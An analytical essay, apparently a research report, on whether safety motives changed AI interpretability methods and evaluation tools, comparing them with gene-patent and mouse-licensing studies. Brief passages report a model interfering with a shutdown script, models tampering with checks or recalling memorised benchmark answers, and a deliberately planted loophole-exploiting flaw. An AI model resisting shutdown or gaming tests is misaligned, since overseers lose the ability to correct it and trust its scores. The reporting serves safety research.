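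Celera was also applying for patents on its genes, and most of those applications failed. Some researchers may have avoided the genes because they expected a patent, rather than because of the contract. Actual gene patents had only a weak effect, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if the average effect was near zero, a few aggressively enforced patents could have done a lot of harm to research on a few genes.

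For someone who wants to shape a tool, formal ownership may matter less than whether strangers can get the tool and start using it without negotiating. A funder who wins a dispute over who holds the rights to some software may achieve very little if outsiders still can't download it.

### What would have to be true of AI tools

The biology results apply to an AI tool only if its terms of access are the main thing keeping people from using it, but the main obstacle is often something else.

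Code is the most similar to the gene data, since it costs almost nothing to copy, but it usually has closer substitutes than the gene data did. Someone studying Huntington's disease needs one particular gene, whereas someone who wants to test a language model can often choose among several programs. So the open license on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, is worth less if a similar framework would have been free anyway. The same goes for interpretability tools that researchers release when good ones are already available.

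Code also needs maintenance. A gene sequence from 2001 is still readable, but a program from 2021 may no longer run with current models. The Jackson Laboratory did the equivalent work for mice by breeding them, maintaining the lines and shipping them. An open license does little good if nobody maintains the program, just as permission to use a mouse does little good if nobody breeds it. Grants for openness should probably pay for maintenance too.

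Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. They are as easy to copy as code, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help, though large models need expensive hardware. If a university can't afford to run a model, free weights won't bring in the newcomers who made openness so productive for mouse research. Free weights could still help with smaller models, or where somebody else pays for the computing. They also allow research that access through a company's website does not, such as examining a model's activations, so there may be no good substitute for them.

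Test sets are the least like genes, because using them can spoil them. Reading a gene's sequence doesn't change the gene, but a model trained on published test questions, even by accident, can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Opening a test set completely might increase its use by 30 percent and make the results worthless within a year. It may be better to publish the scoring code and some sample questions, and keep the other questions private. Outsiders could then check how the test works but would have to trust its owner about the hidden questions.

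What would happen anyway is also less certain for AI tools, because an AI company's plans are harder to know. Williams could assume that the public project would soon make every Celera gene freely available, because the project had announced this and was visibly doing it.

Finally, the measure of use has to reflect actual use. A scientist who cites a mouse has usually done an experiment with it, but a software download may come from an automated system that fetches the same file every night. A 30 percent rise in downloads is therefore much weaker evidence of use than a 30 percent rise in papers.

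### When wider use also does harm

The largest difference between the biology and AI cases is what counts as a benefit. The studies of genes and mice treat additional research as a gain, which is reasonable when the likely products are diagnostic tests and a better understanding of cancer. More research with an AI tool can also advance capabilities as a side effect. An interpretability method that helps one group find deception in a model might help another make its models more powerful.

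Opening a tool probably won't increase every kind of use equally. If it did, it would make a good tool better and a bad tool worse. Suppose a closed tool does 10 units of good and 6 of harm. If openness raises both by 30 percent, the good rises by 3 and the harm by 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2. But if the good rises by 30 percent and the harm by more than 50 percent, the tool would have been better closed.

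The mouse study suggests that the mix of uses does change, because openness brought in new people with new ideas. In biology, that was the best thing about openness. With an AI tool, these newcomers are also the hardest users to predict. One might find a flaw that the developer missed, and another might strip out the safeguards. We can't tell from the 20 to 40 percent rise in citations which is more common.

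Openness is also harder to undo in AI. DuPont could have tightened its terms again for new users, and a mouse colony needs space, food and trained staff. Anyone can copy published weights and pass them on, so a developer who regrets a release can't do much about it. This is a reason to delay some releases. Williams's study allows a rough estimate of what a delay would lose. If the effect in AI is similar to the effect in gene research, holding a tool back for a year of safety testing loses about a year of the work that outsiders would have done with it. That is a large loss for a debugging program, but it could be well worth accepting for the weights of a model that might help people build weapons.

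A developer can also open a tool to some people and not others, as DuPont did when it relaxed its terms for academics and kept its commercial rights. This approach works better for test sets and supervised access to a model than for weights, which recipients can leak. It needn't drive newcomers away, since many were willing to fill in DuPont's one-page form. But Celera's terms were also free for academics and still seem to have discouraged people. Applicants need to know what they are allowed to do, including whether they can share the tool with their students.

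## Interpretability methods

Because interpretability research began without a safety motive, we can see a good deal of what would have happened without alignment groups.

In computer vision, the most common approach was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a classification. Language researchers examined the internals of their networks more closely. By 2016 they were publishing analyses of what networks had learned about grammar, and within a few years they were training probes, plotting which words a model attended to, and searching for neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe recount that the first workshop in this area, BlackboxNLP, met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The association added an interpretability track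 to its main conference in 2020.

Governments and companies had their own reasons to want explanations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started an explainable AI program in 2017 so that soldiers and analysts could tell when to trust a machine's advice. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of mortgage lenders, who are legally required to be able to explain their decisions and so can't use models that nobody can explain. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of one component of language models, justifies reverse-engineering networks by pointing to their use in medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and content moderation.

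As in Manheim's imagined history, this demand would have funded some kind of explanation, though not necessarily an accurate one. A lender mainly needs a reason to give the applicant, which is much less than an explanation of what the network computed.

### How a second community formed

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image classifiers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work, which traced how neurons combine into circuits, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. This research program was new in computer vision. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

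Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. MATS, the alignment training program, became a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Established researchers complained that these newcomers kept reinventing existing work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

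Many of the established researchers later adopted the "mechanistic" label because students and funders were looking for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and expect that if the alignment community lost interest, some funding would disappear but the research would continue.

The safety motive therefore probably increased the amount of interpretability research. If the extra researchers produced results sooner than they would have come otherwise, that is a timing effect, and its size depends on how much of their work duplicated existing research. A team that spends a year rediscovering a published method gains experience but doesn't give the field a new method.

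### Who first patched activations

Activation patching is a standard technique in mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained it to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks the same about Babe Ruth. The researcher then runs the Babe Ruth question again, but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the Michael Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant information.

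In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper published that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. One of them, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues), came from a team at Salesforce, Harvard and the Technion that was studying gender bias in the language model GPT-2.

They gave the model the words "The nurse said that" and looked at what came next. It gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect of the change as the proportional increase in the ratio:

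13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a single neuron to the value it had taken for "man". The proportional change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. In a hypothetical case where the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. They also changed the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value, which measures the direct effect, the part of the word's effect that doesn't pass through the neuron.

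Causal mediation analysis is the same technique as activation patching. Vig and colleagues took it from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate, for example, how much of a drug's effect comes from the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. They used it because a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. Later alignment researchers acknowledged the connection. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes patching as a form of causal mediation analysis and cites the 2020 paper.

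Safety-linked groups can claim some credit for applying activation patching to larger circuits and for writing software that made it easy to use, but no safety program can claim credit for the method's existence or for its early arrival.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their better-known contribution is the sparse autoencoder, which addresses the problem that individual neurons often have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. The features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at a time.

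A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Cunningham and colleagues did it like this:

1. They ran a small language model on a large amount of text and recorded its activations at one layer. For the smaller of their two main models, each activation x is a list of 512 numbers.
2. An encoder turned x into a longer list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b). Each row of M is one feature, and multiplying M by x measures how far x points in the direction of each feature. The numbers in b shift these measurements up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.
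3. A decoder rebuilt the activation by adding up the features in proportion to their coefficients, x̂ = Mᵀc.
4. Training adjusted M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, α times the sum of the coefficients, where α is a number the researcher chooses.

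Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third alone. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty distinguishes them. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the two-feature version and 0.5 for the one-feature version, so training favors the one-feature version.

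The penalty also causes some inaccuracy. Reducing the coefficient from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the autoencoder does slightly better by understating how active the feature is. A larger α gives shorter explanations and worse reconstructions. (Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every feature. Otherwise training could have made a feature ten times longer and its coefficient ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty without making anything sparser.)

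The result is a list of unnamed directions, or features. To name them, the researchers showed GPT-4 text on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. A language model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five features from one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, so these descriptions can be poor guides to what a feature does.

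On average, the features scored much better than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

### Dictionary learning before the safety groups

A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic reported similar work on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They broke down 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that the company found the method in parallel with others.

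Two teams published within weeks of each other, which shows that neither was necessary for the tool to be built. The timing is little evidence of what people outside the alignment community would have done, because both teams had safety motives and could draw on the same online discussions, including a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum that proposed using sparse autoencoders for this purpose.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) is much better evidence on that point. Yun, Chen and colleagues worked at Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University, and their paper gives no safety motive. They assumed that each activation in the language model BERT is a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, plus noise, and learned the dictionary from activations at all of BERT's layers. One of them, Bruno Olshausen, had co-written the 1997 paper that Cunningham and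 colleagues cite for the general method.

Yun and colleagues found a dictionary element that responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country". A simple classifier using only that element's activation at the fourth layer could tell the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3 percent. The result covers only one word, and they chose the element after seeing what it did, but it shows that the dictionary had captured something real. They also found an unexpected element for converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

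The 2023 version improved on the design of Yun and colleagues, who had to solve a separate optimization problem to find the coefficients for each activation. An autoencoder calculates them in one pass, which makes it more practical to process billions of activations. Anthropic went on to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Saphra and Wiegreffe also attribute the burst of follow-up research to Anthropic's results. The safety-linked groups therefore probably brought the large-scale version forward, perhaps by a year or more, though nobody can know when another group would have built it.

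### Looking for a danger nobody has named

A product team usually knows which feature it wants to detect and has no use for 30 million others. To stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, for example, the team can collect a few thousand requests, label the medical ones and train a probe to recognize them.

Someone worried about unknown dangers can't start with labeled examples, because nobody can label examples of a behavior that nobody has thought of. Even a behavior they have thought of may have few examples. Amodei notes that nobody has caught a model deceiving people in a truly realistic setting, and that questioning a model is an unreliable test for deception. A list of features made without labels might include one that nobody would have thought to look for.

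Scientific curiosity was enough to produce an unsupervised method. Yun and colleagues made nearly the same argument in 2021, objecting that probes can only confirm structures that researchers already know about, and they were curious about language rather than afraid of deception. The safety motive therefore mainly affected what people then looked for with the method.

The list is also hard to use. Reading 30 million features at a minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, so researchers have to rely on automatic descriptions of the kind that scored 0.19 for legal terms. The list is incomplete too. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million would be at most 3 percent of those. One concept may also be spread over several entries. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for some apostrophes, another for those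 in phrases like "I'll" and a third for those in words like "don't". If deception is split in the same way, an inspector who monitors one deception feature could still miss most of the deception.

### The tests of 2025

In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at useful tasks. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. On these unfamiliar requests, probes trained directly on the model's activations performed better than probes that could use only a sparse autoencoder's features. The team later made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

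AxBench, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, tested methods for detecting whether a text involves a given concept and for steering Google's Gemma 2 models to give answers that involve it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods was to take the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtract its average activations on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

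These results are less surprising given how autoencoders work. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so anyone who looks only at its features misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. A probe uses the whole activation and is trained specifically to make the distinction being tested.

Both tests named the concept in advance, which is when a probe should do better, and neither measured how well sparse autoencoders find something unexpected. But harmful intent is already known to be important. If a sparse autoencoder can't represent it well enough to match a simple probe, there is less reason to expect a clear feature for a danger that nobody has imagined.

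Nanda told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead, and that its biggest bet, sparse autoencoders, had not met expectations. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of bringing an enormous benefit, but now thought it had a high chance of bringing a medium one. Three months earlier, Amodei had written that the field was on the verge of success and that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

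Nanda now prefers to start with the simplest technique and move to more complicated ones only if it fails. His team used this approach when models appeared to resist being shut down. A model solving ten easy math problems learned that a script would shut it down, and it sometimes interfered with the script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, in which it seemed to think the user wanted it to finish the problems. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance fell to zero, so they didn't need to examine the model's activations.

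This pragmatic turn brings safety researchers closer to what a product team would do anyway. Probes and prompts would have existed without safety motives, so if most of the useful results come from them, the sparse autoencoder's Δu is smaller than its backers hoped. Researchers are still trying to measure or repair the sparse autoencoder's weaknesses, as in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

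### Open tools

Safety-linked groups have released much of their software for free. Nanda created TransformerLens, a library that converts many language models to a common format so researchers can read or change any activation with a few lines of code. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open Gemma 2 models. In 2025, Anthropic released a library for tracing circuits in open-weight models.

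Academics would probably have released free software anyway, because they were already doing it. Vig and colleagues, for example, put their code online in 2020. The closest academic equivalent of TransformerLens is nnsight, from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. It works with models in their original form, and its companion service lets people run experiments remotely on models too large for their own computers. That service may help a student with a laptop more than an open license does, because permission to use a tool and the supply of what is needed to use it are separate problems, as they were in the mouse case.

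TransformerLens came first, and many newcomers learned on it, but it is hard to argue that it gave researchers access they would otherwise have lacked, because nnsight also exists. The case is stronger for Gemma Scope, because training a sparse autoencoder for each layer of a large model takes a lot of computing. A university group that wanted to test an idea about features would rarely have paid for that, and a company with only commercial motives would have had little reason to pay for it and then give the autoencoders away.

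The release also let outsiders find fault with the method. AxBench used Gemma Scope's autoencoders in the comparison that sparse autoencoders lost. This may be their most valuable use so far, because the result gave researchers reason to put their effort elsewhere.

Gemma Scope's benefits may not last long, because an autoencoder fits only the model whose activations it was trained on. As researchers move from Gemma 2 to newer models, the collection loses most of its use. In the formula, λ is high unless somebody keeps paying to train new autoencoders. Software such as TransformerLens stays useful longer if its maintainers keep adding models.

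None of this gave outsiders access to the internals of the models that matter most. Anthropic has described the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't check that description because they can't examine the model's activations.

### From induction heads to H3

People who want to build more powerful AI can use interpretability research too, and one case is well documented. Olah's group at Anthropic discovered induction heads, pairs of components that continue a repeated pattern. One component marks each word with the word before it. When a text has contained A followed by B and A appears again, the other component uses those marks to find the B that followed the earlier A and copy it. In 2022 the group argued that induction heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

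At the end of that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this idea to design a new type of model. Most language models use attention, which compares every word with every other word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by updating a running summary as they process the text. They needed less computation on long texts but were worse at language.

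To find the reason, Fu and colleagues tested models on two small artificial tasks based on Anthropic's account. In the induction head task, a model is given a string of letters containing a special marker and must output the letter that followed the marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must output the number paired with "a". Existing state space models did badly at both. The researchers then designed a layer called H3, in which one part stores recent words and another stores information for the rest of the text. The layer uses multiplication to compare the two with the current word.

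| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. H3 reduced the perplexity gap between state space models and attention from 3.4 points to 0.4. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, calls H3 the first of them to close most of the gap. The next designs followed the same method. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) says that mechanistic interpretability helped inspire its test tasks, and *Zoology* (2023) names the practice "mechanistic design".

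This is a capability side effect, and its size needs the same scrutiny as a program's benefits. Some of what Fu and colleagues used was available without Anthropic's work. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits the associative recall task to Anthropic's 2022 paper, but *Zoology* traces very similar versions to work on neural networks from 2014 to 2017. The induction head task seems to come from Anthropic. It was also more revealing, since Gated State Spaces scored 78 percent on associative recall but barely beat chance on induction.

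Knowledge of induction heads contributed little to the paper's most striking result. A mixed model with H3 layers and two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than attention alone. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so nearly all of the improvement came from mixing the two types of layer, which didn't require knowing about induction heads. The paper's other contribution, a faster way of running these models on modern chips, didn't depend on that knowledge either.

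Anthropic's research probably brought one useful design forward by some months. It is unclear whether this made the most powerful systems arrive sooner, because the leading companies publish little about their architectures.

### The rocket dispute

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that interpretability had come to dominate alignment research because it is useful to AI companies, which can use it to find and fix inefficiencies in their models. The post compared this to the space race, which took 4.4 percent of the US federal budget at its peak. It suggested that the spending was so high because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post advised researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" and quoted the Hyena team on its use of interpretability benchmarks.

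Commenters disputed both the history and the analogy. One pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, that spacecraft were little use for delivering nuclear weapons, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the reverse. The author accepted this but still doubted that NASA would have had nearly as much money without a national security motive.

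One critic said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway, and that a paper introducing a new architecture is poor evidence that the architecture is any good. The critic thought researchers like interpretability because they can define a project, make progress and see quickly whether it worked, which few other alignment problems allow. Another commenter answered that Olah's work had influenced how many people think about neural networks, much as a good algebra textbook does, even if nobody can point to a product that came out of it. The critic replied that companies tend to underfund such diffuse benefits, so these wouldn't be why companies favor the field.

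Another suggestion was that interpretability trains people for well-paid engineering jobs, which attracts applicants and makes employers comfortable hiring them. Others agreed that this might draw people into the field but doubted that companies funded the research for that reason. This theory also has different implications from the post's, because working in a field can help someone's career even if its findings aren't useful to industry.

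The critics made the stronger case about 2024. Hyena and H3 show that interpretability can help capabilities, but not that companies and charities funded it for that reason. A company that wanted only better products had more profitable things to fund, including RLHF. The post's warning about the future was more reasonable, and several of its critics agreed that better interpretability would probably become useful for capabilities. The author later stood by the claim that the field has strong potential to boost capabilities.

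### Commercial use by 2026

Some of the warning has since come true. After the dispute, Goodfire raised a large funding round and OpenAI showed interest in buying the company, so commercial money is now a larger part of the default path. Amodei had already written in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that highly value explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more themselves.

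Model designers are using the tools too. *HydraHead* (2026) used activation patching and a related method to find out what the parts of a trained model's attention layers do, then used the findings to decide where a new model should use each type of attention. But not all of this should count against safety programs as part of H, because patching goes back to the gender bias research of 2020, and architects could have used it even if the alignment community had never taken it up.

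*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized, lists H3 among many cases in which interpretability led to better models, going back to a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. It reports no comparable success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or solve the problem.

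Potts advised the field to achieve more visible improvements in models and to "diversify away from AI safety". That may be good advice for interpretability as a science, but if the field follows it, a funder who wants to shape the tools toward safety could see that influence fade.

Safety uses have also grown, as OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire shows. But OpenAI's political and commercial reasons for the agreement would now exist even if charities stopped funding the field.

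### Design, openness and safety orientation

The case that safety motives shaped the design of these methods is weak. Researchers at ordinary companies and universities had already developed patching and dictionary learning, and had argued for unsupervised methods on scientific grounds. Safety-linked groups made dictionary learning practical for large models, but this mostly meant it arrived sooner, and the 2025 tests suggested that having it early was less valuable than it had seemed. These groups' most original work on methods is probably circuit analysis of language models, including the discovery of induction heads. That work also had the clearest side effect of advancing AI capabilities.

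Safety motives have modestly increased the openness of interpretability tools. Free code was already normal in academic research, and for some years part of the alignment community made its own results harder to find. The main gains came from expensive tools that a company trained and gave away, above all Gemma Scope. These tools need regular replacement, so a funder who wants to preserve this benefit should pay for new autoencoders on current models rather than for more software licenses.

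The safety motive made the most difference in directing interpretability research at safety problems. Customers who wanted reasons for a loan decision and linguists who wanted to know whether a model understood verbs had little cause to look for hidden objectives. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Commercial demand for explanations would have been slow to produce this sort of exercise, which doesn't depend on any one method and so can continue despite the disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

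Its value so far is mostly potential, because the flaw was artificial and Potts could not name a real safety problem that interpretability had solved. Amodei writes of AI progress in general, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Safety-minded people have influenced what interpretability researchers look for more than the tools they use.

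## Evaluation suites

The tests in an evaluation suite are separate from the software that gives them to a model, scores the answers and saves the results. The same software can run a test of school mathematics or a test of whether a model will help someone build a bomb. A safety motive can therefore shape either one without changing the other.

### Free software before Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024 under the permissive MIT license. EleutherAI, a research collective that trains open language models, had released its open-source evaluation harness years earlier, and Stanford had released HELM, also open source, in 2022. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) therefore wrongly calls Inspect the first open-source tool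 for evaluating AI, and AISI can't claim much credit for the license or for the existence of free evaluation software.

The older programs were mainly suited to tests that pair a question with a short answer. EleutherAI's harness gave researchers a common way to run standard academic benchmarks on many models. HELM compared models under uniform conditions and scored them for bias and toxic language as well as accuracy, so ordinary academic evaluation already addressed everyday harms.

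A shared way of running tests is valuable whatever the motive for building it, because small differences in the software can change the results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 14 benchmarks for which HELM also had results. On ten of them, their rankings of the models mostly agreed with HELM's, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four the average was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts include worked examples and theirs did not. The two sets of results had only three models in common, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that two careful teams can run the same test and disagree about which model is better.

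### An agent evaluation from start to finish

Inspect differs most from the older programs in its support for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix bugs in real software, is one of the agent tests available for Inspect. In one of its tasks, the login code of the web framework Django queries the database even when nobody has entered a username. An agent evaluation of this kind has six parts:

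1. The dataset supplies the bug report, a copy of Django's code from before the fix, and the information needed to score the answer.
2. The solver controls how the model works. A simple solver sends one prompt and collects one reply. An agent solver calls the model repeatedly and shows it the result of each action, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.
3. The tools are what the model can use to act, such as a command line and a text editor. Here the model finds the login function and adds a line that makes it stop if the username or password is missing.
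4. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run, so that mistakes or attacks don't affect other machines.
5. The scorer runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass.
6. The log keeps the model's messages, its actions and the score.

A company that sells a coding assistant needs all six, but a safety tester needs more from several of them. A product team's sandbox mostly has to contain accidents, such as deleted files. A safety tester may tell a model to break into a computer, and has to be sure that the model attacks only the practice target.

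The solver matters more to safety testers too. A product team can test a model inside its own product, but a safety tester wants to know what the model could do if someone else built better software around it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of an easier version of SWE-bench with an early agent design and 28.3 percent with a later one. Testing with only the early design would have underestimated the model's score by a factor of about ten. Inspect makes it easy to swap solvers and can run agents built with other companies' software.

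Product teams often need only a score and a few failed examples. Safety testers also have to read successful attempts, because a model might pass by tampering with the checks. AISI's *Inspect* describes two more features with an obvious safety use. Testers can set rules for approving a model's actions before the model takes them, and people can attempt the same computing tasks as models, which helps when a risk threshold compares models with human experts.

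These features all have uses outside safety. Companies that sell agents have to run untrusted code and find out what went wrong, and they need this more as agents get more freedom. Commercial developers would therefore probably have built most of Inspect's features eventually. AISI had reason to build them earlier and to combine them in one free package.

### Who uses Inspect

In 2026 AISI published an account of Inspect's adoption. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous capabilities, has built an open-source platform on it. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

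Apollo's decision is the most informative because Apollo gave up something that already worked. Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken "months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. Inspect therefore gave Apollo a head start of some months, and every other organization that would have built the same features saves that time too. If, hypothetically, 20 organizations would each have spent six months of one engineer's time, Inspect saved ten years of engineering.

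AISI chose these examples itself, and the adopters it names are mostly safety organizations. The contributor count is hard to interpret, since one person may have written a sandbox and another corrected a spelling mistake. Still, the count has grown quickly. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* put it at over 50 in 2024, when the collection held only dozens of tests.

There is some evidence of wider use. Allaire, who created Inspect, says its early contributors included frontier AI labs, though he doesn't name them or say what they used it for. The collection includes most of the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report, so a product team with no interest in safety could use it. Independent researchers have used Inspect too. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used it to run AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, on 19 models. Like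 the newcomers in the mouse study, they could start from a working tool instead of building one.

Inspect should last longer than most of its tests. Each new test in its format gives people another reason to use it, as in Arthur's model, and the software still works after AI models master a test. But someone has to keep funding its maintenance. AISI says it will keep updating its guide, and the growing number of outside contributors may make Inspect less dependent on one government's budget.

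### SWE-bench Verified

In 2023, academic researchers released SWE-bench, a test built from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI adopted it as one of several tests of whether its models could act autonomously. Autonomy is a risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks catastrophic dangers.

OpenAI found that the test underestimated models because some tasks were almost impossible. In one task, the bug report was about a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, the model had to make the function produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

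OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. The review rejected 68.3 percent, mostly for unfair tests or vague descriptions. In August 2024 OpenAI and the original researchers released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original test to 33.2 percent. It also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so OpenAI hadn't simply selected easier problems.

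Safety and sales teams both have reason to fix a test that scores models too low. A safety team might otherwise release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and a sales team dislikes low scores. Both wanted the impossible tasks removed, so it is hard to find anything in the cleaned test that only a safety team would have added. It contains no checks for sabotage or deception, for example. OpenAI also notes that researchers who built an agent called Agentless were working on the same problems at the same time. Somebody would probably have released a cleaned version within about a year, though perhaps with less careful checking.

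The test's safety purpose soon mattered less to its users. OpenAI had cleaned up the test partly to warn of danger, but companies began advertising their scores whenever they released a major model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes the test as measuring the skills needed for coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code. According to Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed OpenAI's evaluation team, people outside OpenAI don't understand the Preparedness Framework well.

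SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred coding test for 18 months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

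That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, so little legitimate improvement was left to measure.

Some of the improvement also came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add six points to its score. Its reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also probed models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, Gemini 3 Flash from only a problem's identification number.

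OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the material, because it came from public websites. A safety tester might have written new problems and kept them secret, but that would have cost more and made the test harder for others to use. Using public material helped the test spread but shortened the time it was useful.

SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, is losing its usefulness faster than the older benchmark did. OpenAI later reported that scores on its public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and has since audited that test as well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". In the value formula, λ is very high for a public coding test, so a funder who pays for one should also budget for its successor.

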